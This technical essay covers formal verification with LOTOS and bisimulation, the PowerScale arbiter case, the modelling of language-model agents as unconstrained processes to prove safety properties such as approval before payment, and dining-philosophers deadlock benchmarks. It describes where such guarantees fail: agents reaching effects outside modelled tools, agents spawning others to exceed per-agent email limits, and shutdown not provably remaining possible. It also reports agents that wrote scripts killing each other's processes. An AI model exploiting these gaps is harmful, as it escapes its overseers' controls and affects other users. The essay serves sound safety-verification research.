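Strong bisimulation is a congruence without exceptions, and it is useful for checking that rewriting a model has not changed its behaviour. Garavel arrived at his short Algorand model in four stages, starting from 769 lines, and used CADP to confirm that all five versions were strongly bisimilar, with and without malicious nodes. With four honest nodes, the versions had between 20,665 and 24,599 states, and all minimised to 12,059. One of his rewriting rules lets a modeller write the shared ending of two alternatives only once. He warns that the corresponding rule for a shared beginning is wrong, for the same reason that P1 differs from P2.

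Some models are still too large for refinement. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) fits a decision tree to sampled transitions and uses it to divide the states into candidate blocks. A logic solver then checks this division against all transitions, and any counterexample is added to the sample. Because the solver checks all transitions, the sampling does not weaken the result. The method can handle infinitely many states, provided that each has a bounded number of successors. However, the solver needs the transition relation as a formula, which is available for ordinary code but would have to include billions of weights for a large language model.

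### The PowerScale bus arbiter

An industrial case from the 1990s shows these pieces working together. The computer maker Bull used a multiprocessor design called PowerScale in its Escala servers. The processors shared an address bus and a set of data paths, and an arbiter controlled access to them. In *Specification and Verification of the PowerScale™ Bus Arbitration Protocol*, Chehaibar, Garavel and colleagues (1996) set out to prove that the arbiter, which one of them had designed, worked correctly.

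The first model described the whole architecture in 2,000 lines of LOTOS. It was too large to check exhaustively, yet too vague in some critical places. A second model, of 760 lines, covers only the arbiter and the parts of the system it interacts with. It has two processors, whereas the real machine has up to ten devices on the address bus. A processor in the model may request the address bus, the data bus or both, and the model omits the contents of its messages. The memory controller has two registers for incoming data, each with room for one item. The arbiter serves waiting requests in rotation. When both registers are full, it grants the data bus only to the memory controller and keeps its place in the rotation.

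The team wrote four requirements as small transition systems. They compared each one with the arbiter model after hiding every action the requirement did not mention.

1. Every bus request can always be followed by the matching grant. For this they used branching equivalence.
2. While one processor waits for a bus, the arbiter grants at most one request from the other. For this they used the safety preorder, a one-way simulation that skips internal steps.
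3. When both processors request both buses, they get the data bus in the order in which they got the address bus. This was again a safety preorder check.
4. No processor can send data while both registers are full, and it is always possible to free one. The requirement is simply a buffer with two places, and they compared it under branching equivalence.

The first requirement guarantees only that a grant remains possible, not that it will arrive. As Chehaibar and colleagues acknowledge, the model contains internal loops and no fairness assumption, so the other components can in principle run forever while a request waits. The second requirement avoids this problem by setting a limit on overtaking, which makes it a safety property that a one-way comparison is enough to check.

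The team simulated the model interactively and fixed some deadlocks they found. They then tried to generate the full transition system, but the machine had 40 megabytes of memory and ran out after about 580,000 states. So they divided the model into three parts and minimised each under strong bisimulation.

| Part | States generated | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176,810 | 6,746 |
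| 2 | 8,882 | 183 |
| 3 | 588 | 237 |

The team grouped processes that interact heavily, rather than following hardware boundaries, because such processes restrict each other and so keep the number of combined states down. Even after minimisation, the parts had a potential product of about 290 million states, and an attempt to build it also failed. The checker therefore explored the combination on the fly, visiting only the states needed to check each requirement. Every check took less than a minute, and all four requirements held.

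Chehaibar and colleagues found no error in this arbiter, which they attribute to the engineers having already tested and simulated it. They then modelled a variant that the designers had considered and dropped, in which the arbiter always moves on in its rotation after a grant to the memory controller, even when the registers are full. The checker found that this variant violated the second requirement. The proof for the real arbiter covers one of its three operating modes and two processors. The team argued that checking one of the five data paths is enough because they work independently. For the address bus, they pointed out that the LOTOS text takes the number of processors as a parameter, but they checked no more than two.

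## Modelling a learned agent as a non-deterministic process

The engineers who checked the PowerScale arbiter modelled it from its design, which one of them had produced. A trained policy has no such design, so verifiers usually model it as a process that can do everything the agent might do, and possibly more. Anything impossible for the process is then also impossible for the agent. This inference works for only some properties, and it depends on several assumptions about the deployment that can be false.

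### Grouping histories into states

A policy defines a transition system whose states are histories, with a step from each history $h$ for every action $a$ such that $\pi(a \mid h) > 0$. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes language-model agents in this way, with past interactions as states and token sequences (replies, code edits or tool calls) as actions. Every step makes the history longer, so no state recurs and the system is an endlessly branching tree. Minimising the tree would require showing that different histories lead to the same behaviour from then on, which nobody can do for a large language model. A limit on the context length makes the number of states finite, but still far too large for any checker.

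Labelling the agent's actions is also a problem. Basic LOTOS has only finitely many labels, one for each gate. Full LOTOS can attach data to a gate, so a single gate could carry the text of any email, but then a step that sends an email has a separate version for each possible email.

Modellers deal with both problems by discarding information. They choose a function $\alpha$ that assigns each history to one of a few abstract states, and a function $\beta$ that assigns each action to one of a few labels. The model then has the step

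$$\alpha(h) \xrightarrow{\beta(a)} \alpha(h\,a\,o)$$

whenever $\pi(a \mid h) > 0$ and $o$ is a possible response to $a$. One history in a group is enough to give the whole group a step, and the size of the probability no longer matters.

Suppose an agent can ask a person for approval and make payments. Let $\alpha$ record only whether an approval has arrived since the last payment, and let $\beta$ keep the tool's name and drop its arguments. If the policy would pay without approval in only one history, say after a misleading email, and then with probability 0.02, the model has a `pay` step from the unapproved state. The model does not show how rare the step is or which email causes it.

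Grouping also adds runs to the model that the real agent cannot produce. Even if the agent always gives up after three requests for approval, the model allows unlimited requests, because $\alpha$ does not count them. A checker may then report a violation that takes ten requests to reach. The modeller has to recognise this as a false alarm and split the group.

In return, the model becomes much smaller. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the reduction on a model of Estonian elections with voters, an election authority and a coercer, none of which were learned agents. They removed variables from the model and allowed any step that was possible for at least one reachable value of those variables. With four voters and three candidates, the full model had 79 million states and the smallest abstract version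 had 400,000. With five voters, the full model no longer fitted in memory, while the abstract one had 7.1 million states. Kim and colleagues saw no easy way to automate the choice of variables and recommend relying on a domain expert to make it.

### Why safety carries over

A model $M$ is an over-approximation of a deployment $D$ if it allows everything $D$ can do. Formally, $M$ must simulate $D$ under the one-way simulation that skips internal steps, which we used for two of the arbiter's requirements. This simulation relates the initial states of $D$ and $M$, and from any pair of related states, $M$ can match every step of $D$ and reach a state related to $D$'s new state.

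$M$ can match any finite run of $D$ step by step, because each match leaves it in a related state from which it can match the next step. $M$ can therefore perform every sequence of visible actions that $D$ can. So if a checker has shown that no run of $M$ violates a safety property of visible actions, no run of $D$ does either.

The proof does not use probabilities, because the model already allows every sequence of actions that a sampling agent could follow in a run. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a version of this theorem for the software that carries out an agent's actions. Their safety properties may refer to the state before a step, the action the agent chose, the resulting effect and the state afterwards. They also machine-checked the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

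The same reasoning applies to many other statements about all runs of a system, but not to statements that something remains possible. A model that over-approximates a deployment can include steps that the deployment lacks, so a person may always be able to shut the agent down in the model even though nobody can in the deployment.

### Why freedom from deadlock may not

A process that does nothing is deadlocked from the start, and every model over-approximates it. An over-approximation can therefore be free of deadlock even when the real system can deadlock.

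The same thing can happen with an agent that is always willing to act. Consider a partner that only ever offers $a$, and two models of an agent:

```
process Partner [a, b] := a; Partner [a, b] endproc

process Menu [a, b] :=
  a; Menu [a, b] [] b; Menu [a, b]
endproc

process Own [a, b] :=
  i; a; Own [a, b] [] i; b; Own [a, b]
endproc
```

The composition `Partner |[a, b]| Menu` never deadlocks, because the partner does not offer $b$ and the two perform $a$ forever. `Partner |[a, b]| Own` can deadlock, because the agent may take the second internal action and then offer only $b$. `Menu` still over-approximates `Own`, since relating every state of `Own` to the single state of `Menu` gives a simulation. A proof that `Menu` cannot deadlock with this partner therefore does not apply to `Own`, which is usually the faithful model of an agent that samples its tool calls. *Algorithms for Synthesizing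 Priorities in Component-based Systems* (2011) gives a similar example with two components, and adds that a model that allows too little behaviour is no more reliable for checking deadlock than one that allows too much.

Discarding the text of messages can hide deadlocks in the same way. If a tool waits for a well-formed request, an agent that keeps sending malformed ones will never proceed. In a model where the two synchronise only on the gate `request`, the exchange always succeeds. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) studies this kind of simplification for Petri nets, another notation for concurrent systems, and finds that it preserves safety properties of all runs even when it does not preserve deadlocks.

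Chaki, Clarke and colleagues, in *Automated, Compositional and Iterative Deadlock Detection* (2004), trace the problem to how groups of states refuse actions. A group can take a step if any member can, so it refuses an action only if every member does. They instead record, for each group, every action that at least one member refuses. If the groups in a composed system never jointly refuse every action under this rule, the real system has no deadlock.

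The stricter count can produce false alarms. Suppose a group contains two states, one offering only $a$ and the other only $b$. Each state refuses one of the actions, so the group is treated as refusing both, and the check reports a possible deadlock even with a partner that always accepts either. Chaki and colleagues' program then looks for the reported run in the actual components. If the run does not exist there, the program splits a group and tries again. Their components were C programs, and the method found a bug in a real-time operating system. Checking whether a run exists is much harder with a trained policy, because a run that never appears in samples may still be possible.

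Bolognesi and Brinksma's relation `red` avoids this particular false alarm because it compares refusals as well as actions. After any sequence of actions, `Own` can refuse $a$ or $b$, but never both. An agent that always picks $a$, one that always picks $b$ and one that picks at random all reduce `Own`. If such an agent deadlocks with its surroundings, then `Own` in the same surroundings can reach a point where no further visible action is possible. A check of `Own` would find that point as either a deadlock or an endless sequence of internal actions.

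Proving liveness requires still more. The theorem of Kim and colleagues covers "eventually" formulas only because it is restricted to infinite runs on which time keeps advancing, which rules out deadlocks. Fairness assumptions cause a separate difficulty. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) constructs a valid simulation that matches a run of the implementation to a run of the specification in which one request is never answered, even though the specification's liveness condition forbids this. The table summarises what a modeller can conclude from a proof about the model.

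| Proved of the model | If the model allows every real action | If it also allows every real refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No payment precedes its approval | holds in the deployment | holds in the deployment |
| The system never deadlocks | may fail | holds, if the model has no endless internal run |
| Every request gets an answer | may fail | holds, if the deployment has no endless internal run and the proof assumed no fairness |
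| A shutdown remains possible | may fail | may fail |

### From the model to the deployment

The simulation relation is a mathematical object, and arguing that it holds between the model and a running deployment requires five premises.

1. Every effect that an agent can have passes through a gate of the model.
2. Every real step at those gates corresponds to a step of the model.
3. The model allows every action to which the policy gives a non-zero probability.
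4. The models of tools and users also allow everything that the real ones can do.
5. Whatever the model treats as a single step happens as a single step.

Moon and Varshney call the first premise effect exclusivity. It fails if the agent's process can reach the network or the file system without going through the modelled tools, or if a flaw in the operating system lets it do so. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. Many agents also have a general-purpose tool, such as a command shell. All their effects may then pass through the single gate `run_command`, which satisfies the premise but leaves almost nothing to prove, because a deletion and a directory listing have the same label. Moon and Varshney accept this limitation and conclude that the strength of a guarantee depends on how narrow the agent's set of actions is. Software outside the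 agent can make the premise true by removing every route that bypasses the modelled tools.

For real steps to correspond to modelled ones, the functions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must classify real events correctly. This is easy when $\beta$ reads a tool's name or a payment's amount, which ordinary code parses anyway, but hard when the label depends on meaning. For example, checking that no agent emails personal data requires separate labels for emails with and without such data, and a program that decides which label each email gets. If that program is a learned classifier, each mistake it makes can give a real step the wrong label. Moon and Varshney therefore leave out properties such as truthfulness.

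The correspondence also fails if the model comes from logs. *AgentGuard* (2025) turns an agent's observed inputs and outputs into events and learns a probabilistic model from them. Such a model omits every step not yet observed, so it is not an over-approximation, although it can support estimates.

Modellers can easily idealise tools and users. A modeller might give a payment service two responses, `paid` and `failed`, but the real service may also make the payment and then time out, so the agent tries again and pays twice. A convention in LOTOS makes it easy to idealise users by accident. Bolognesi and Brinksma assume an unspecified observer, possibly a person, who is always ready to take part in any visible action. If a modeller leaves the gate `approve` open to the outside, the model therefore has an approver who is always ready to approve. To represent a real approver, the modeller must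 write a process for the person that may also refuse or never respond.

The last premise matters because LOTOS actions are instantaneous, whereas a language model can take minutes to produce its next action. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, divides each agent operation into reading shared data, generating a response and writing the result, and treats only the write as atomic. Suppose two agents each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If the process model has a single action `increment`, the result is always 7. If reading and writing are separate steps, both agents can read 5 and both write 6. The single-action model has no run ending in 6, so it is not an over-approximation, and a safety proof about it does not apply to the real agents. Giving the two steps separate gates fixes this but adds states.

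### Sampling and the unconstrained process

The premise about non-zero probabilities has the largest effect on what a model can look like. A language model computes a score $z_t$ for each token $t$ (a word-piece) and converts the scores into probabilities by the softmax formula

$$p(t \mid h) = \frac{e^{z_t / T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u / T}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the temperature $T > 0$ controls how evenly the probability is spread. An exponential is never zero, so apart from numerical rounding every token has some probability in every context. The probability of a tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a call has 20 tokens and each has a chance of one in a million, the whole call has probability $10^{-120}$. Nobody will ever see it happen, but it isn't zero, and a model that follows the premise strictly must allow that call in every state.

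Only some ways of choosing tokens give any token a probability of exactly zero. A mask does this to forbidden tokens before the software samples, for example to force the output to follow a grammar. If the grammar lists three tools, the agent cannot call a fourth, and the modeller can safely leave it out. Many systems also discard all but the most probable tokens at each step, which sets the probability of the rest to zero. But which tokens the software discards depends on the scores, so nobody can tell in advance which calls it rules out. Always taking the most probable token would in principle leave one action per history, but the modeller would still need to know which action it is, and Khan notes that even this method is not fully deterministic in practice.

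A modeller can instead omit very improbable actions and bound the resulting error. If the omitted actions have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ after every history, a run of $n$ steps departs from the model with probability at most $n\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a thousand steps, that probability is at most one in a thousand. The result is then no longer a proof about all runs, and experiments must establish the bound $\varepsilon$ for every history the agent may meet, including those that contain text written by an attacker.

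Without a mask or such a bound, the only faithful model is the unconstrained process, which may at any moment take or refuse any action at its gates. For an agent that works with two locks it is

```
process Any [takeR, takeS, freeR, freeS] :=
     i; takeR; Any [takeR, takeS, freeR, freeS]
  [] i; takeS; Any [takeR, takeS, freeR, freeS]
  [] i; freeR; Any [takeR, takeS, freeR, freeS]
  [] i; freeS; Any [takeR, takeS, freeR, freeS]
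  [] i; stop
endproc
```

The last line models an agent that ends its work without warning. Every agent with these four gates reduces `Any`, whatever its training, so a proof that uses `Any` stays valid when the developer replaces the model. Moon and Varshney get the same effect in Dafny by representing the language model as a procedure without a body. The verifier has only the procedure's return type, so it must prove the property for every value of that type.

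The two-lock example shows how much a proof loses by this. Suppose we replace both agents with suitably renamed copies of `Any` and keep the two lock processes. Each agent is then in one of six states: undecided, committed to one of its four actions, or stopped. Each lock is free, held by A or held by B. All $6 \times 6 \times 3 \times 3 = 324$ combinations are reachable. At most one agent holds each lock in every state, because the lock processes enforce this by themselves. The second version of the original system was free of deadlock because its agents took R before S. `Any` doesn't have to follow that rule, and 119 of the 324 states are deadlocks.

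Many of these deadlocks come from details of the lock model. For example, an agent that tries to free a lock it doesn't hold waits forever, whereas a real lock manager would return an error. Moon and Varshney require that every action have at least one step in every state, and they model a rejected action as a step without effect. If the locks reject impossible requests in this way and the agent then chooses again, the only deadlocks left are the nine in which both agents have stopped. In eight of these, an agent has stopped without releasing a lock. However, an agent can now repeat a rejected request forever, so some of the deadlocks have been replaced by possible livelocks.

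If a safety property holds when `Any` replaces the agents, it follows from the ordinary code around them. If it fails with `Any`, the real agents may still satisfy it, but that depends on their training, and a proof would need facts about the policy that nobody can determine by inspecting the weights.

### How current work represents the language model

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as a non-deterministic oracle inside a finite-state machine. The machine represents the software that runs the agent's loop, and the oracle may give any answer whenever the loop calls the model. A hand-written function assigns each event to one of about 120 states, named by category (such as memory or tool), operation (such as read or write) and resource. Fang provides 23 property templates in linear temporal logic. One requires a person's approval before any high-risk tool call, and another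 forbids sending an email after a deletion.

In principle, a checker could explore every choice of the oracle, and the result would depend on which sequences of events the software allows. If the software allows any event after any other, the machine is in effect the unconstrained process, and the approval property fails. If the software blocks high-risk calls until approval arrives, the property holds whatever the oracle chooses.

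In the reported experiments, Fang ran an agent based on GPT-4-turbo, with 15 tools, on 15 synthetic scenarios and checked a recording of each run against the templates. The analysis detected violations with a score of 86.67%, the average of precision and recall. A much simpler method that checked conditions before and after each action scored 80%, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the harder scenarios the score of Fang's method fell to 78%, though it found all six violations that human annotators had labelled catastrophic. These figures measure how well a program recognises violations in completed runs. They do not show that an agent is incapable of a violation, which model checking the machine itself could establish. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for such agents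 and rated *AgentVerify* at high risk of bias.

Other researchers model agents differently. Khan treats each call to the language model as deterministic in its inputs, which suits systems that replay recorded outputs but leaves out most of what a sampling agent may do. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, represent a model call as an opaque function, specifying only its input and output types. In their workflows, one named participant decides each branch, and the others learn the outcome from a message. The decision is an internal choice, as in `Own`, but the other participants adapt to it instead of waiting for an action that will never occur.

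*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) keeps the neural networks in the model, including networks with memory, and makes only the environment non-deterministic. Verifying this model can prove facts about what a particular policy does, which is by definition impossible when the agent is modelled as an unconstrained process. But verification is undecidable in general for runs of unlimited length, and Fang regards direct verification as computationally intractable for large language models.

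### Agents that create agents

So far the number of agents has been fixed. A coordinating agent, however, may start new agents while it works, and those may start others. LOTOS can express this with a process that calls itself inside a parallel composition:

```
process Agent [work, spawn] :=
     i; work; Agent [work, spawn]
  [] i; spawn; (Agent [work, spawn] ||| Agent [work, spawn])
endproc
```

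After $n$ spawns there are $n + 1$ agents, so a program that lists all the states never finishes. *Deriving analysable Petri nets from Lotos specifications* (1990) states that no nontrivial property of unrestricted LOTOS is decidable, and restricts the syntax so that every description yields a Petri net that existing methods can analyse. For identical agents, such a net records how many are in each local state, but not which ones. With twenty agents and four local states each, this reduces about a trillion combinations to 1,771 possible sets of counts.

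The gates are a separate obstacle, because the two-lock system had gates for particular agents, such as `A_takes_R` and `B_takes_R`, and a third agent would have none. Full LOTOS can use a single gate and attach the agent's number as data, but an unlimited number of agents would again require infinitely many labels. Agents in LOTOS also cannot send each other gates, although real agents do something similar when they pass on the address of a new shared document. Later notations, the best known being the π-calculus, let processes send each other channels for this reason.

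For some safety properties, the number of agents does not matter. Suppose that all agents, including any added later, act through the same gates, and that the labels do not show which agent acted. A single unconstrained process can then produce any sequence of actions that the agents produce together. If the system blocks payment until an approval arrives when it is composed with one unconstrained process, it will also do so with any number of agents.

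Properties that refer to individual agents are different, because an agent may be able to start others. Suppose a checker has proved that the software limits each agent to three emails. An agent can still cause thirty to be sent by sending three itself and starting nine others that send three each. The proof remains correct, but the limit no longer protects recipients. The designer would have to limit the total, or make new agents share the allowance of the agent that created them.

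Whether a system deadlocks can depend on the exact number of agents. Suppose the scheduler can run four agents at once, and an agent that creates another keeps its place while it waits for the result. With up to four agents, every agent has a place and the system never blocks. But if each agent in turn creates one more, the fifth cannot start until one of the first four gives up its place, and all four are waiting, directly or indirectly, for the fifth to finish. An exhaustive check of all systems with one to four agents would miss this deadlock.

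If software caps the number of agents, a checker can in principle examine every case up to the cap, though the state space may be too large. In the Estonian model of Kim and colleagues, even the smallest abstraction grew from 7.1 million states with five voters to about 120 million with six. Bollig and colleagues fix a finite set of participants for each workflow, but also allow a planning model to write a new workflow while the system runs. Their guarantee of deadlock freedom also applies to the new workflow if it is well typed. This handles agents whose roles are known when the planner writes the workflow, but not an agent that another participant creates partway through on its own initiative.

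## Deadlock: what a proof shows and what experiments measure

The two-lock example had one deadlock, but its state table could not show how often real agents would reach it. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured this for language models playing the dining philosophers, a closely related puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork and keeps it, nobody ever eats. The rules are also simple enough to check exhaustively, so we can compare proof and measurement on the same system.

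### Language models at the table

At each timestep a philosopher chooses one of four actions: grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release everything it holds, or wait. Grabbing a fork that someone else holds has no effect. If two philosophers grab the same free fork at once, the one with the lower number gets it. A philosopher with both forks eats for one timestep. The software then frees both forks, and the philosopher is hungry again. Each philosopher's prompt includes what it holds, how many meals it has had and whether its two forks are free, but nothing about the rest of the table. The prompt also includes the goals, which are to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's total meals and share them evenly.

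An episode lasts at most 30 timesteps. It ends early and counts as a deadlock if every philosopher is hungry and holds exactly one fork. The table gives the results for five philosophers who act simultaneously and cannot talk.

| Player | Episodes | Deadlock rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2% to 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2% to 74.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1% to 85.5% |
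| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1% to 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| Random actions | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3% to 29.7% |

The first version, from February 2026, covered GPT, Claude and Grok, and a revision in June added the other rows. Newer models have since replaced all five.

Every model did clearly worse than random play except GPT-5.2, whose interval overlaps with that of random play. A likely reason is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In one recorded episode, three GPT-5.2 philosophers each decided to follow a consistent order and picked up their right forks, which immediately caused a deadlock. A consistent order helps only if it ranks the forks, as in the two-lock system where both agents took R before S. "Right first" does not rank the forks, because one philosopher's right fork is the next one's left. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems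 in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the same conformity in newer models. When 30 copies began a software project at the same time, 18 created a branch with the same name.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini, the model that failed most often.

| Condition | Deadlock rate | 95% interval | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.0% | 74.4% to 96.5% | 0.146 |
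| One round of messages | 86.7% | 70.3% to 94.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0.0% | 0.0% to 16.1% | 0.557 |
| Memory of the last five timesteps | 90.0% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 0.272 |
| Prompt without goals | 100.0% | 83.9% to 100.0% | 0.000 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 5.0% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.585 |
| Prompt to wait now and then | 0.0% | 0.0% to 16.1% | 0.275 |
| Prompt with a grab order | 0.0% | 0.0% to 16.1% | 0.733 |
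| Ten philosophers | 10.0% | 3.5% to 25.6% | 1.111 |
| Taking turns | 0.0% | 0.0% to 11.4% | 0.057 |

A single round of messages did not help, and GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65%. The messages arrived one timestep late, and GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements only 29% of the time. With three rounds before each action, the agents could settle who would go first. The February version concluded that language models struggle to coordinate simultaneous actions. The revision instead attributes the failure to the protocol around the model, since one extra paragraph in the prompt removed the failure. However, the experiments with prompts, memory and several rounds of messages used only Gemini, with 20 episodes per condition.

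### The exhaustive check

An exhaustive check can model each philosopher as an unconstrained process that may choose any of the four actions at any time. Without meal counts, the state records only who holds which fork. Each fork is either free or held by one of the two philosophers beside it, so five forks have $3^5 = 243$ assignments.

Consider first the ends of timesteps at which nobody is in the middle of a meal, so that no philosopher holds two forks. If a given philosopher holds both forks, the other three forks can be in $3^3 = 27$ states, which gives $5 \times 27 = 135$ assignments to remove. This count includes twice every assignment in which two philosophers hold both their forks. Such philosophers cannot be neighbours, because neighbours share a fork. There are five possible pairs, each leaving one fork with three options, so 15 assignments must be added back. Three philosophers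 would need six forks. The number of configurations is

$$243 - 135 + 15 = 123.$$

For larger tables it is easier to go around the table fork by fork. Call a fork F if it is free, B if the philosopher just before it holds it, and A if the philosopher just after it holds it. The only forbidden sequence is A followed by B, which would give the philosopher in between both forks. With rows and columns in the order F, B, A, the allowed sequences form the matrix

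$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the number of configurations for $N$ philosophers is the trace of $M^N$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of $M$ are 0 and $(3 \pm \sqrt{5})/2$, so this number is

$$c_N = \left(\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\right)^N + \left(\frac{3-\sqrt5}{2}\right)^N.$$

This gives $c_5 = 123$ again. The two non-zero eigenvalues multiply to 1, so $c_{10} = c_5^2 - 2 = 15{,}127$.

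All of these configurations are reachable in one step from a table with all forks free. Each philosopher who should end up with a fork grabs it, left or right, and the rest wait. No two philosophers reach for the same fork.

Exactly two configurations meet the benchmark's deadlock test, one in which every philosopher holds only the left fork and one in which every philosopher holds only the right. If every philosopher holds one fork and one of them holds its left fork, the neighbour on that side cannot hold the same fork as its right one, so it must hold its own left fork, and the same argument applies to each philosopher around the table. Including the timesteps in which someone is eating raises the totals to 243 and 59,049, all reachable within two steps, but none of the added configurations meets the test.

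The verdict is therefore the same for five philosophers and for ten, although Gemini's measured deadlock rate differed ninefold between the two sizes. In both cases the test can be met, and a shortest counterexample has every philosopher picking up the left fork. The verdict also holds for every other row in the table, because messages, memory and prompts do not change what a philosopher can do. Even taking turns leaves both configurations reachable, since the philosophers can pick up their left forks one after another.

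The share of bad configurations does not predict the deadlock rate either. With five philosophers, two of 123 configurations are bad (1.6%), and Gemini deadlocked in 90% of episodes. With ten, two of 15,127 are bad (about 0.013%), and it deadlocked in 10%. The rate depends on the probability of each choice, which the model does not include, and on whether the agents choose alike. If each philosopher independently grabbed left with probability 0.9 on the first step, all five would do so with probability 0.59, and all ten with probability 0.35. Each agent may also have behaved differently at the larger table, because the prompt mentions the number of philosophers.

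### Deadlock, livelock and timeout

The two configurations that the benchmark labels as deadlocks are not deadlocks in the transition-system sense, because every philosopher can still release its fork. Calling them deadlocks assumes that no philosopher will do so. Whether that is true depends on the agents, as two LOTOS descriptions of a philosopher show. In both descriptions, `eat` also frees the two forks.

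```
process Stubborn [left, right, eat, drop] :=
  left; right; eat; Stubborn [left, right, eat, drop]
endproc

process Yielding [left, right, eat, drop] :=
  left; (  right; eat; Yielding [left, right, eat, drop]
        [] drop; Yielding [left, right, eat, drop] )
endproc
```

Once five Stubborn philosophers all hold their left forks, no step is possible and the system is deadlocked. Five Yielding philosophers can always drop their forks, so they never deadlock. But they may all pick up their left forks, drop them and start again forever, which is a livelock.

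A timeout means only that the run ended before the agents succeeded. They may have been deadlocked, livelocked, or about to succeed. In the benchmark's transition system, waiting is a step that leads back to the same state, so agents that wait forever are in a livelock. A log that stops after 30 timesteps is not enough to tell whether they would have kept waiting.

Identical agents can fail in all these ways. If five philosophers always made the same move, the table could be in only three configurations: no forks held, all left forks held, or all right forks held. Nobody could eat, because eating requires one philosopher to hold two forks while a neighbour holds fewer. The philosophers might hold their forks forever, keep grabbing and releasing them, or each wait for someone else to begin. The benchmark would stop the first two of these runs at the same moment and give them the same label.

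Some of its reported deadlocks are timeouts. When philosophers took turns, the deadlock rate was still 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for Grok 4.1. In the affected Claude episodes, the agents alternated between waiting and grabbing unavailable forks until time ran out. Hasan and BusiReddyGari acknowledge that these were not circular waits, but counted them as deadlocks because the agents had made no progress for a set number of timesteps.

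It is unclear what counts as progress here. When Gemini's philosophers took turns, they averaged 0.057 meals per timestep, or about 1.7 meals in 30 timesteps, and their deadlock rate was 0%. Their average score for sharing meals evenly was 0.746. This score runs from 0, when one philosopher ate everything, to 1, when all ate equally, and an episode without meals scores 1. With five philosophers and $m \geq 1$ meals, the score is at most $(m-1)/4$. If a share $z$ of the episodes had no meals, the average score is at most

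$$z + \frac{1.71 - (1 - z)}{4} \approx 1.25z + 0.18.$$

A value of 0.746 requires $z$ to be at least 0.45, so at least 14 of the 30 episodes ended without a meal. If progress means eating, Hasan and BusiReddyGari cannot have applied the same rule to Gemini as to Claude. If it means any change in who holds the forks, Gemini's episodes may have been closer to livelock. They may also have been too short. Under random play, meals per timestep fell from 0.303 to 0.048 when philosophers took turns, which suggests that each timestep was one philosopher's turn. If so, each philosopher had only six turns per episode.

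The same two researchers tested newer models in June 2026, in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. Five philosophers took turns in a random order for five rounds, and each model played 30 episodes. The test for deadlock was again whether every philosopher held one fork.

| Model | Deadlock rate | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 0.105 |
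| Grok 4.2 | 10.0% | 0.076 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 0.057 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 0.020 |

Eating was a separate action here, so a meal took three turns. No philosopher could eat twice in five rounds, so the last column cannot exceed 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 reached about half of that. Mistral-Small avoided deadlock in 25 of its 30 episodes, but none of its philosophers ever ate. It would still rank above GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on deadlock rate alone, and also on the combined reward, which gives a large bonus for avoiding deadlock. The results do not show whether GPT got worse at the task between versions, because the prompts, tools and episode lengths differ from those in the first benchmark.

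Livelock and stalling also occur outside the puzzle. Anthropic asked three agents to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. Some wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, so all three kept working but none could finish. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, November 2026) tested frontier models by giving each of several simulated users an agent and letting the agents share resources such as a budget. Some teams stalled as they grew.

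True deadlock is a practical risk where agents use ordinary database locks. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that an agent may think for minutes between reading a shared object and writing to it, whereas a database transaction usually takes milliseconds. Agents also read widely, for example by searching a whole repository, so each one locks many objects. More agents then wait for each other, and deadlocks become routine. Long waits also make timeouts less informative. A database operator who sees no change for ten seconds has good reason to suspect a deadlock, but an agent that holds a lock for that long may still be generating its answer.

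### What fairness assumes

No proof can show that a philosopher eventually eats if the model allows endless runs in which it does not. A fairness assumption excludes some of those runs. It has nothing to do with the benchmark's score for sharing meals evenly. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, compare many such assumptions, of which three matter most here:

- Progress: a system that can take a step eventually takes one.
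- Weak fairness: if something remains possible without interruption from some point on, it eventually happens.
- Strong fairness: if something becomes possible again and again, it eventually happens, even if it is impossible in between.

Suppose a philosopher waits for a fork that its neighbour keeps using. The fork is free between the neighbour's meals, but not continuously, so weak fairness allows the neighbour to take it every time. Strong fairness requires the waiting philosopher to get the fork eventually, provided the model contains a step in which the philosopher takes it.

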